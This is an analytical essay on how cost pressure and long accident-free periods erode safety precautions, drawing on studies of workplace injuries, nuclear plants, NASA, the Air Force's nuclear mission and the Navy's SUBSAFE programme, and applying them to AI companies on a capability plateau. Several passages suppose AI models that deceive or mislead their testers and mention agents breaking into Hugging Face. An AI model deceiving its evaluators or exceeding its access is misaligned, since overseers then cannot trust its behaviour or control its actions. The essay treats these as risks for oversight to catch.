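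*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) similarly finds that safety for ordinary employees gets worse after a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain power over how it operates. The paper attributes this to the lenders' demands for lower costs. An AI company could face the same pressure while it still had cash in the bank.

Filer and Golbe reported a contrary result in 2003, finding that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Their sample was small, and Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that firms short of money cut safety in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule. An AI company that shortened its safety tests might likewise break no rule. The cut would be hard to detect from the company's accounts, since even industrial firms rarely track what they spend on safety.

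### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete on price. The utilities had been able to charge customers enough to cover their costs, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors before and after their sale with those that the utilities kept. Fires, serious enforcement actions and malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power became less common at the sold reactors, and workers received less radiation. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to lead to more accidents.

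Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method of such studies, looking only at emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The claim that the sales made reactors safer is therefore in doubt, but neither study found that the sales made reactors more dangerous. The events are so rare that the studies might have missed a small deterioration.

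Hausman explains the result by what an idle reactor costs its owner. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so every day of operation brings in a large profit at market prices, and a safety problem that shuts the plant stops that income. This incentive depends on future profits and on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs.

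The new owners were under commercial pressure but weren't short of money. Hausman describes the reactors' operating profits as tremendous. Her findings are compatible with those of Rose and of Cohn and Wardlaw, because a company can compete fiercely and still have plenty to spend on maintenance. During a plateau, an AI company might face fierce competition without making large profits.

### Why cuts to prevention tend to continue

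Companies often fail to notice that they have cut safety too far, even when accidents cost them money. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why. Skipping prevention raises output at once because it frees up time for production. Equipment and procedures take a while to deteriorate, so the cut at first appears harmless. Faults then accumulate and repairs take up more time. Output falls, and managers cut prevention again to restore it. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

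Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, has ten engineers who maintain its AI products and work a combined 400 hours a week. The products have 20 underlying faults, and each fault causes two hours of repairs a week. Ten new faults appear every quarter. The engineers spend 80 hours a week on prevention, just enough to remove ten faults a quarter, and have 280 hours left for new features.

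Then sales slow, and Larkfield halves the time for prevention. It uses the freed 40 hours for new features, though it could have laid off one engineer and saved the salary. Larkfield now leaves five faults in place every quarter.

| Moment | Prevention (hours a week) | Underlying faults | Repairs (hours a week) | New features (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 80 | 20 | 40 | 280 |
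| Just after the cut | 40 | 20 | 40 | 320 |
| One year later | 40 | 40 | 80 | 280 |
| Two years later | 40 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Just after a second cut | 0 | 60 | 120 | 280 |
| Six months after that | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |

For a year the first cut looks like a success. After two years the engineers have less time for new features than they had before the cut, but by then Larkfield has also changed its products and lost some experienced staff, so its managers can blame those changes instead. Cutting the remaining prevention brings back the lost 40 hours. This gain lasts only six months, but it confirms the managers' belief that the engineers had been wasting time.

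Reversing the first cut after two years would also be painful. Going back to 80 hours of prevention a week would only keep the number of faults at 60. To get down to 20 in another two years, Larkfield would need 120 hours a week, which would immediately cut time for new features from 240 hours to 160. A company that cut prevention because it was short of money is unlikely to accept that.

Repenning and Sterman use an example to show how managers come to blame staff. A manager demands six more productive hours a week from each worker. Each worker gains two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees all six and concludes that the workers had been slacking, overestimating the effect of extra effort threefold. Workers often hide the skipped work, so the manager has no reason to reconsider.

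The theory comes from a small number of cases. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) studied two improvement programmes in one division of an American carmaker, interviewing 56 people after both had finished. They deliberately chose a dramatic success and a disappointment. In the successful programme, the division cut the time it took to make electronic parts from about 15 days to less than one. In the other, engineers facing deadlines abandoned a new way of designing products, and managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. The success suggests that the trap is avoidable, and because the same executive led both programmes, his leadership alone can't explain the difference.

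The 2001 article draws on more than a dozen case studies in several industries, and *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis. Still, it is easier to fit an explanation to a known failure than to predict one. The injury studies support one part of the theory, because injuries rise in the year or two after debt rises, but they don't show whether managers blame the wrong cause.

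### Why the studies disagree

Prosperity can also make work more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, which sell at world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. A high price gives the mine more money for safety, but it also makes lost production more expensive, and the second effect was stronger. When a mine received more cash without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell. The oil comparison in Cohn and Wardlaw's study resembles this last case, because the workplaces received oil money but did not produce oil.

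Accidents also differ in how they affect revenue. A factory usually keeps running after a worker is hurt, and the firm pays later through lawsuits, higher wages and lost productivity. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the total at roughly $99,000 per injury, though they advise treating the figure with caution. A reactor shutdown costs the owner income the same day. Managers short of money this quarter therefore have an immediate reason to prevent a shutdown, but can put off thinking about injuries.

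Outside scrutiny seems to help as well. Financial pressure did less harm where unions were strong or government customers could take their business elsewhere, and perhaps at the airlines inspectors watched most closely. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events. The correlation held when the study controlled for many other differences between reactors, but it doesn't show that the longer reviews caused the improvement.

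### Which conditions hold for alignment work

Some AI failures quickly cost the developer money. If a company's AI agent deletes files, the customers who lose them complain and may cancel, so even a struggling company has a reason to fix the problem. But a model that deceives its testers and still does its job well continues to earn revenue. A shortage of money would therefore probably shift safety work towards the failures customers notice. A company might neglect the dangers its alignment commitment was meant to address while truthfully reporting that its products had become more reliable every year.

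For such hidden failures, the capability trap lacks even its late warning. If the faults in the Larkfield example needed no repairs, the first cut would give the engineers 40 extra hours every week indefinitely. The faults would still accumulate, but nothing in the company's output would reveal them until one caused a disaster. (Organisations that fly spacecraft or look after nuclear weapons can also go for years without a warning.)

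The people harmed also differ. Workplace injuries hurt a firm's own employees, and a firm with a bad record may have to pay more to hire. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a firm's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, yet firms short of money still appear to have cut safety. The victims of an AI disaster might never have dealt with the company. Hausman notes that limited liability leaves a nuclear operator with too little private incentive for safety, and an AI company likewise can't pay out more than it owns.

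Regulators can count a reactor's unplanned shutdowns, but there is no standard count of alignment failures inside an AI company, so outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. Governments have some power to stop revenue, as the US Commerce Department showed when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. To create an incentive like the one at nuclear plants, they would have to use that power predictably, in response to dangers they could observe before a disaster.

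The mining study partly supports the optimists' argument that delay costs a company less during a plateau, at least if customers are also buying less. Chips that nobody is renting could then run safety experiments cheaply. But the company also has less cash, and it may give up the chips to save money. In the mines, the value of lost production mattered more than cash, but this may not be true of AI companies that depend on investors to cover large losses. In the race model, safe conduct also becomes harder to sustain when revenue per step falls.

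None of these studies covers a financial shock as large as the one some AI companies could face. OpenAI's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was about minus 109%, whereas one standard deviation among Rose's airlines was 7.6 percentage points. The figures of 5% to 12% therefore can't be used to estimate how deep the cuts would be. OpenAI can afford such losses as long as investors keep funding them. If investors stopped during a plateau, the company might resemble the reactor owner who expects to close soon, with little future profit to protect and a product that people still use every day.

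## Safety organisations in long periods without accidents

Organisations that fly spacecraft, guard nuclear weapons or operate submarines can go for decades without learning that they have cut safety work too far, because their worst accidents are rare even when precautions are poor. An AI company would be in the same position on a plateau if it ran much the same models for years without a catastrophe. NASA and the US Air Force let their precautions weaken during long periods without accidents. The US Navy's programme to keep submarines from flooding also slipped, but the Navy noticed before it lost a submarine.

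### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as movement within three limits. Past the first, the organisation goes broke; past the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and past the third, an accident becomes likely. Managers push work away from the first limit by demanding savings, and staff push it away from the second by looking for easier ways to do their jobs. Over time, both pressures move work towards the third limit, which nobody sees until they cross it.

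One of his examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The ship had become less stable because a shipyard had added equipment, truck companies had overloaded their vehicles and the passenger office had let too many people aboard. The managers of the route had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where a different berth meant the crew had to dock in a new way. The managers also pressed for quick departures, and the crew adopted time-saving habits. Each group did its own job more cheaply or quickly, and none could see what the others had done to the margin of safety.

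Hazardous systems usually have several overlapping safeguards, so that a single failure does no harm. Rasmussen points out that this also hides failures, because nothing visible happens when one safeguard lapses. Under pressure to save money, the others tend to decay as well.

Suppose ten dangerous faults a year arise in Larkfield's models, and four independent checks each miss one fault in ten. All four miss the same fault about once in 1,000 years. If Larkfield drops one check to save money, the expected wait for an accident falls to 100 years. Dropping a second cuts it to ten years. With two checks left, Larkfield still has a 60% chance of having no accident in the next five years, and its managers would take those years as evidence that the two dropped checks had been a waste.

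*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a computer simulation to test Rasmussen's theory that cost and workload pressures make organisations drift towards unsafe practices, and it reproduces the drift. This shows that the theory is coherent, but not how often real organisations drift. Rasmussen worked largely from court reports on disasters, which leave out organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe.

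Jens Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns were a lasting remedy, because they counter the pressure to cut costs only for as long as somebody keeps them going. He preferred to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise working near it. This is hard for an AI company to do, because nobody knows exactly where that limit is.

### How a known fault becomes normal

In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process, which she called the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone cutting costs or breaking rules. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains it as a gradual change in which people come to define an abnormal event as normal. The account below follows the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), which compares the loss of Challenger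 with the loss of Columbia 17 years later.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers did not expect hot gas to damage them. When engineers first found an eroded ring after a flight, they analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, partly because there was a second ring behind the first. They then treated similar erosion on later flights as expected, and slightly worse erosion was only a small step beyond what they had already accepted.

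In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad. Hot gas eroded the first of the two rings sealing a booster joint and reached the second. The engineers realised they needed to test how cold affected the rings, but they decided the tests could wait because the second ring was undamaged and they thought Florida was unlikely to be that cold again. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA closed the joint's entry in its problem-reporting system.

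The night before Challenger's launch on January 28, 1986, was very cold. Engineers at the company that made the boosters were worried but had no test data to support their concerns, and NASA in effect asked them to prove that a launch would be unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

At each step the engineers followed the official review procedure and had some evidence for their decision. Their mistake was to treat each safe return as strong evidence that the shuttle was safe. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger was lost. If each flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen more than a third of the time.

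An AI company could go through the same sequence with a model that occasionally misleads its testers. The first case would cause alarm and an investigation. If the investigation found that a second safeguard had caught the problem, the company might release the model, and the twentieth case would get only a line in a routine report. A plateau would give this process more time, because the company would keep the same models and their faults for longer.

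### What NASA lost between Challenger and Columbia

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's safety staff had been "silent". It recommended a safety office at headquarters with direct authority across the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office within months but did not give it direct authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

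By early 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, some people thought NASA had overreacted to the Rogers report. The agency set out to cut the shuttle's budget by 3% to 5% a year. Other precautions weakened over the following decade.

| Precaution | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Headquarters manages the shuttle programme | NASA returned control to the Johnson Space Center in 1996, as before Challenger; the official in charge called it "a safety issue" and resigned |
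| Government engineers check the contractors' work | NASA cut the mandatory inspection points by more than half |
| Enough experienced staff | The shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002 |
| NASA treats the shuttle as an experimental vehicle | A 1995 advisory report called it "a mature and reliable system" |

The cause was partly political. Competition with the Soviet Union had justified NASA's budget, and that justification weakened when the Cold War ended. NASA kept its ambitions, including a costly space station, while its budget stopped growing. The agency lost 13% of its purchasing power in a decade, but the shuttle programme lost about 40%, because the White House insisted that the station's cost overruns be covered from the human space flight budget. An AI company on a plateau could do something similar if it kept its product plans after the excitement that had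 attracted their funding was gone.

NASA's leaders did hear objections. When staff warned that budget cuts would affect the shuttle's safety, Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency, told an audience in 1994 that he thought the warning was "a bunch of crap". When the 1995 report called the shuttle mature, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fatal fire in 1967, replied that this description "smacks of a complacency" and that the design might never be mature enough to freeze.

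The effects of the cuts were hard to see at the time. A 1994 review found that the first savings came mostly from greater efficiency. In November 1996 the same advisory panel judged that the reorganised programme had not created unacceptable risks. Another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risk, but only in 1999, after several close calls. NASA did correct course, though late, when it began hiring again in 2000.

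Pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft. The designers had not allowed for this, but NASA already expected to replace some heat-resistant tiles after every flight, so it came to treat foam damage as maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters, and managers gave the event a lower classification than similar ones before it. Three months later, foam hit the wing of Columbia. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage in orbit, but managers decided they did not need any. Columbia broke apart on its way home on February 1, 2003, and its crew of seven died.

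The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so its close fit with her theory does not independently confirm the theory. The budget cuts of the 1990s probably explain less about NASA's reasoning on the foam than about its safety staffing, since NASA had reasoned the same way about the O-rings before the cuts. However, the cuts did remove people who might have challenged that reasoning.

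From 1996, the Navy's reactor programme taught more than 5,000 of its people about NASA's Challenger accident, but NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

### The Air Force's nuclear mission after the Cold War

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed to be unarmed. Staff had ignored the checks that should have caught the mistake, and nobody noticed it for about a day and a half. The warheads did not go off and nobody was hurt, so the Air Force got its warning with less harm than NASA did.

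The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) concluded that the service had paid less attention to its nuclear mission since 1991 and that expertise had declined as fewer people had nuclear experience. It also found that inspections needed a common standard. Even so, the reviewers judged the security and safety of the weapons to be "sound". The Defense Science Board (2007), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also looked for systemic causes and made 16 recommendations.

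Garamone (2008), in *Task Force Recommends New Air Force Nuclear Command*, reports that the Air Force had also mistakenly sent nuclear missile components to Taiwan in 2006. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general in June 2008, and asked James Schlesinger, a defense secretary in the 1970s, to lead a review. Schlesinger's panel proposed putting the Air Force's missiles and bombers under one command.

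An official report from that autumn, quoted by The Washington Times (2009), found a "serious erosion" of senior attention, expertise, resources and discipline. In 2008 the Air Force failed five of its 22 nuclear inspections. That was the fourth year since 1992 with at least five failures, so inspectors had found serious problems well before Minot. The count is a poor measure of the trend, though, because failures can also rise when inspectors become stricter.

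Schlesinger's second report, in December 2008, found that the defense secretary's office had also neglected nuclear policy and oversight. The office was responsible for outside supervision, and it had lost interest in the same years as the people it supervised. Gates disciplined nobody this time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Second Bite*.

Some of the loss of attention was reasonable. The Cold War had ended, and the United States needed fewer weapons on alert. In the terms used for AI companies, a smaller nuclear force was a justified revision. But each remaining warhead was as dangerous as before and needed the same care. The Air Force let its care decline as the mission shrank. A stalled AI company could let its monitoring of models already in use decline in the same way.

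The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that Schlesinger's panel moved from fixing the problems to promoting nuclear weapons, partly because Gates had also asked it to bolster the credibility of the deterrent. People who wanted a larger nuclear mission had a reason to blame Minot on a loss of commitment to that mission. That explanation may still be right, but the inspection results and the loss of experienced staff are better evidence for it than the panel's general complaints. Within months of its first report, when reform is easiest, the panel praised the Air Force as "immensely responsive" to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

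### SUBSAFE and the loss of the Thresher

The Navy's most advanced submarine, the Thresher, sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best guess at the cause. The ship had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only as far as they could without delaying the ship. They found 14% of those substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in all. One or more probably failed. Seawater then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

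The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and within two months it created the submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. The programme's only purpose is to keep water out and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. It does not cover fires, weapons or whether the mission succeeds. For each class of submarine, engineers identify every structure and component that matters for this purpose, and SUBSAFE's rules apply to all of them.

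SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, divides authority among three parties. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule and must follow the safety rules. A separate technical authority writes those rules, and only it can approve exceptions. A third office runs SUBSAFE and audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea after construction or a major overhaul, the programme manager presents the case for certification to the other two, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle programme controlled both the engineering and the safety work, and could waive requirements more easily.

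Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. A worker who welds a pipe inside the boundary signs a record of the weld, and others record the material and the test results. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy can't certify the work, even if the weld is good. On the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, and they couldn't. Nobody has to prove that a submarine is unsafe, because it stays in port if the evidence of safety is missing.

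A certificate also has to stay valid. Anyone who later opens up a certified system must record the work, test the system and sign to confirm that it has been restored. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at fixed intervals, even if nothing seems wrong. An AI company could similarly repeat its safety tests on models already on sale after every significant change, and at least once a year even if nothing has changed.

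SUBSAFE has two main kinds of audit. One examines a particular submarine and a sample of its records. The other examines an organisation, such as a shipyard, a contractor or the Navy's headquarters, to see whether its procedures still work. The second kind is more useful against drift, because procedures can decay while every submarine still passes its audit.

The Navy teaches its staff about the loss of the Thresher every year. They watch a film about the ship and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while an instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. Most of today's staff were born after the Thresher sank in 1963, so they have to learn about the loss through training. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on the first trials of the submarines they worked on, which gives them a personal interest in making the submarines safe.

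### The loss record and the lapse of the 1980s

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Between then and October 2003, when Sullivan testified to Congress, it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and the evidence suggests the programme would not have saved it.

At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years instead of one. That difference is too large to be chance, but SUBSAFE can't account for all of it, because the earlier losses include the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s, and submarines improved in many other ways.

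The programme lapsed after about 20 years. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation, and in September 1985 it made the safety office independent within the directorate responsible for submarines. Audits then found discrepancies, and several certified components failed. A group of senior engineers investigated, and their work became more urgent after the Challenger disaster. They found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and saw that staff had begun to treat firm requirements as goals.

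The Navy drifted in the same way as NASA, despite having much better defences against it. It caught the drift because auditors were looking for missing paperwork and poor procedures, which appear long before a submarine sinks. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the limit of safe operation visible, and audits do this by setting a stricter limit well inside it.

Money remained a problem, although the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure. The Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998, for a net gain of only 300, and Sullivan told Congress that further cuts made him worry about the quality of future oversight. His testimony is also the main source for the programme's success, but he was responsible for its technical rules, so his admissions are more persuasive than his praise.

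### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a separate organisation that belongs jointly to the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear reactors from design to disposal. The engineers who set the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to an office that checks other people's work. They don't answer to the managers in charge of cost and schedule.

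The director serves for at least eight years. A director who expects to still be there in year seven has less reason to make savings that cause problems in year five. Eight years is also longer than most capability plateaus an AI company would need to plan for, so one leader could lead the company through an entire plateau.

Naval Reactors writes down the reason for every technical requirement. Someone who wants to drop a requirement 30 years later can check whether the reason still holds, instead of guessing that the requirement was too cautious. Leaders also ask for dissenting opinions. If nobody dissents from a proposal, managers have to examine it critically themselves.

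By 2003 the Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This is much stronger evidence than a short run of safe shuttle flights. If accidents happened once in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of a run this long without one would be below 1%. The record also held for two decades after the programme's founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, retired in 1982. This matters because he had run the programme for more than 30 years, and its early record might reflect his character more than its rules.

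### A checklist for institutional constancy

In the 1990s the political scientists Todd La Porte and Ann Keller asked what would make the public trust an institution to look after a hazard such as plutonium for many generations. They grouped the conditions for institutional constancy under steadfast will and capacity to act. Steadfast will requires a formal goal of keeping the original commitment, leaders who insist on it, norms that each generation of staff passes to the next, and pressure from regulators and public watchdogs. Capacity to act requires the skills to do the work, rewards for doing it, money to pass on knowledge, analysis of effects on future generations, and the ability to find and repair early failures.

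The table scores the four cases, leaving out the analysis of future effects, which matters more for plutonium waste than for spacecraft and submarines.

| Condition | NASA, 1986–2003 | Air Force, 1991–2007 | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal goal | On paper | On paper | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders insist on it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norms survive turnover | Yes, including harmful ones | Weakened | Yes, after a lapse | Yes |
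| Outside pressure | Many critics without a veto | Weak | Mostly inside the Navy | Mostly inside government |
| Skills and rewards | Cut, and safety careers lost prestige | Fragmented | Yes, but short of staff | Yes |
| Passing on knowledge | Weak during a long hiring freeze | Weak | Yearly training and permanent records | Reasons recorded for every rule |
| Finding and repairing early failures | Found but not repaired | Uneven inspections | Yes, in the mid-1980s | Yes |

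Hindsight may have inflated the successful organisations' scores. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also chose the two Navy programmes for their good records, so it would have left out a programme with the same rules but bad luck.

NASA faced more outside pressure than any other organisation in the table. Auditors, advisory panels and expert committees repeatedly found the right problems, but none of them could stop a launch. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for every flight, but Columbia flew before NASA had adopted anything like it. The Navy's safety staff had fewer outside allies, but they could keep a submarine in port. For an AI company, a safety team with a veto is probably more useful than a larger number of critical reports.

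La Porte and Keller also distinguish constancy, which means keeping a promise and changing methods when necessary, from inertia, which means keeping habits whether or not they still serve the promise. NASA's culture was very stable, and its confidence from the Moon landings survived new leaders, reorganisations and a fatal accident. That stability did more to preserve the agency's habits than to protect its astronauts. SUBSAFE's rules changed 37 times in their first 11 years, while its purpose stayed the same. A safety framework that never changes during a plateau would therefore not prove that a company had kept its commitment.

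They also warn that constancy becomes harder when the economy weakens, because a promise to protect people in the future then competes with urgent present needs. NASA and the Air Force both had to do their work with fewer people, and even SUBSAFE came under strain. The studies of factories and airlines support the same conclusion.

### How far the comparison applies to AI companies

All these organisations faced a known physical hazard. Seawater pressure at a given depth is always the same, and engineers can measure whether a joint will withstand it. AI companies have tests for deception, but they have no test that shows as reliably whether a model is safe. A company could copy SUBSAFE's signatures and records exactly and still certify a dangerous model, because the recorded test results would be weak evidence of safety.

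Goble, Bier and Renn distinguish two types of vigilance in *Two types of vigilance are essential to effective hazard management*. One is watching for known warning signs, which requires focus and a strong framework. The other is watching for surprises, which requires people who question the framework. Each can interfere with the other. SUBSAFE is very good at the first type, partly because it deals only with flooding. An AI company would need more of the second type, which is harder to audit and easier to cut because nobody can say in advance what a team looking for surprises will find.

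The lack of a past disaster may matter less. SUBSAFE began after a disaster, but Naval Reactors did not and has never had a reactor accident, so it teaches its staff about Challenger instead. An AI company could likewise teach its staff about other organisations' disasters or its own near misses. OpenAI accepted expensive new monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but by the fifth year of a plateau most of its staff might know of the incident only secondhand. NASA forgot much of the lesson of its own disaster within ten years, so retelling the story every year may do more good than having lived through it.

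The Navy's submarine programme differs from an AI company most in its public funding. The Navy pays for its submarines, writes their safety rules and supplies their crews, so no rival can win customers by offering uncertified submarines sooner. An AI company that held back a model for lack of safety evidence could lose business to a less cautious competitor. It would also have to pay its safety staff out of its own revenue, whereas Congress can fund a safety programme through decades without accidents. Public funding does not guarantee that an organisation will maintain its precautions, since NASA and the Air Force were also publicly funded and both neglected them when budgets tightened.

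An independent body might supply some of what a company lacks. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with about 3,200 staff, checks Air Force rockets before launch and has no stake in the cost or the schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for launches under this system and 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and customers differed, so the checks may explain only part of the gap. The Air Force pays for the checks because it wants its satellites to reach orbit. An AI company's customers would have less reason to pay for tests of a danger that falls mostly on other people, so a similar body for AI would probably need legal backing.

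A plateau would make the Navy's methods easier to use. Detailed requirements take years to write, and Rasmussen thought that such rules work well only when technology is stable. In 2026 an AI company's tests can be out of date before it finishes running them. If models changed little for five years, engineers could learn how they fail, write requirements for them and build up a record of each model. But people would also be more likely to call the models mature and propose fewer checks, as NASA's advisers did with the shuttle nine years after Challenger. The company would then need an official who could refuse the proposal and who would stay in office longer than the people making it.

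## Ownership and charters meant to protect a founding purpose

If an official can refuse to weaken a precaution, their job is only as secure as the jobs of the people who appointed them. At a company, those people answer to the owners, and some founders have tried to choose owners who would keep to the founding purpose after the founders were gone. A few of these arrangements are more than a century old. Those at AI companies are much newer, and only OpenAI's has been through an open fight over who is in charge.

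### Companies owned by foundations

The physicist Ernst Abbe, co-owner of the German optics firm Carl Zeiss, created a foundation in 1889 and gave it his shares soon afterwards. The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen left Carlsberg to a foundation he had set up in 1876 to support science. Another Danish foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) calls such an owner an industrial foundation and defines it as an independent non-profit whose most important goal is to preserve a business.

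Foundations that own companies are expected to be even more patient than family owners. The founder gives up the shares for good, so later generations can't sell them. Nobody has a personal claim on the profits, and outsiders can't easily take the company over. A foundation also can't dissolve itself while its purpose remains valid, except in bankruptcy.

Patience matters for safety research because the benefits of the research come late. A manager who discounts the future at a yearly rate d values a benefit t years away at 1/(1 + d)^t of its size. American managers on average use a rate about twice their company's cost of capital. If the cost of capital is 10%, research worth $100 million in ten years is worth about $39 million today, but a manager who uses a 20% rate values it at about $16 million.

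In Danish data, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates often say, citing the Danish research, that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others. If yearly survival rates were constant, a foundation-owned company would have a 94% chance of surviving a five-year plateau, compared with 75% for other companies.

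The gap probably overstates the effect of the ownership, because founders tend to hand over a firm once it is established, after the years in which most young companies fail. The low borrowing may matter more for safety, since Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at firms whose debts had grown. German foundation-owned firms also borrow cautiously, but they pay and dismiss workers much as comparable firms do, and earn slightly less. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* calls such foundations "no panacea", because their performance depends on the people who run them.

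### When the company outlives its purpose

A foundation that exists to preserve a company succeeds if the company survives. An AI company founded for safety might have to hold back its best product or even close, and a foundation that owned it in order to preserve it would have reason to resist.

Zeiss survived two world wars and the division of Germany, when the eastern state took over the works in Jena and a western company formed in Oberkochen. Abbe's statutes had given workers rights that were unusual for the time, including pensions and paid holidays. But during the Second World War, while the foundation still owned the company, the firm broke Abbe's promise to its workers by using forced labour to make military equipment.

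In 2007, Carlsberg's foundation changed its own charter, which had required it to hold a majority of the brewery's shares. The new charter let it hold less than a majority as long as it kept most of the votes. That allowed Carlsberg to issue shares and buy part of a British rival. The change was modest, and the foundation still pays for science, but it loosened its rules because the business was growing.

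The Hershey Trust, which controls most of the votes in the American chocolate company, supports a school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single stock. Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the trustees gave up. Keeping the company arguably did some harm to the purpose its founder had in mind. The case shows that a public official can enforce a charity's obligations against the wishes of its trustees.

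Novo Nordisk's recent trouble is closer to a plateau. Its share price fell by more than half after mid-2024 as Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs. The foundation, which holds about a quarter of the shares but three quarters of the votes, wanted a faster and more thorough change of directors than the board did. In October 2025 the chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chair. A patient owner can evidently act quickly, and the foundation did so to speed up a commercial recovery.

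Public laboratories have outlived their missions too. Olof Hallonsten and Thomas Heinze studied the national laboratories of the United States and Germany, many of which were created for nuclear research. The laboratories survived by gradually adding new fields alongside old ones and converting equipment to other uses. SLAC in California, for example, opened in the 1960s to study subatomic particles. By 2009 its main accelerator was driving an X-ray laser for chemists, biologists and materials scientists.

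Whether that was mission drift depends on how broadly one describes the mission. SLAC largely stopped running the particle collisions it was built for, but it still gave scientists large machines that no university could afford. It also changed because researchers had learned how useful X-rays were, so the revision was mostly justified. An alignment laboratory that moved into making chatbots more reliable could defend the change in a similar way. To judge that defense, outsiders would have to know whether anyone was still working on the original problem.

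### What commercial income does to a mission

Microfinance lenders offer small loans to poor people whom banks turn away. Critics feared that lenders who needed to make money would move to richer customers, who take larger loans. In 2010 Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm published a study of 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years. They found that the average loan size had not grown across the sector and that lenders had not shifted towards city customers. But lenders with higher profits tended to make larger loans, while those with lower costs tended to make smaller ones.

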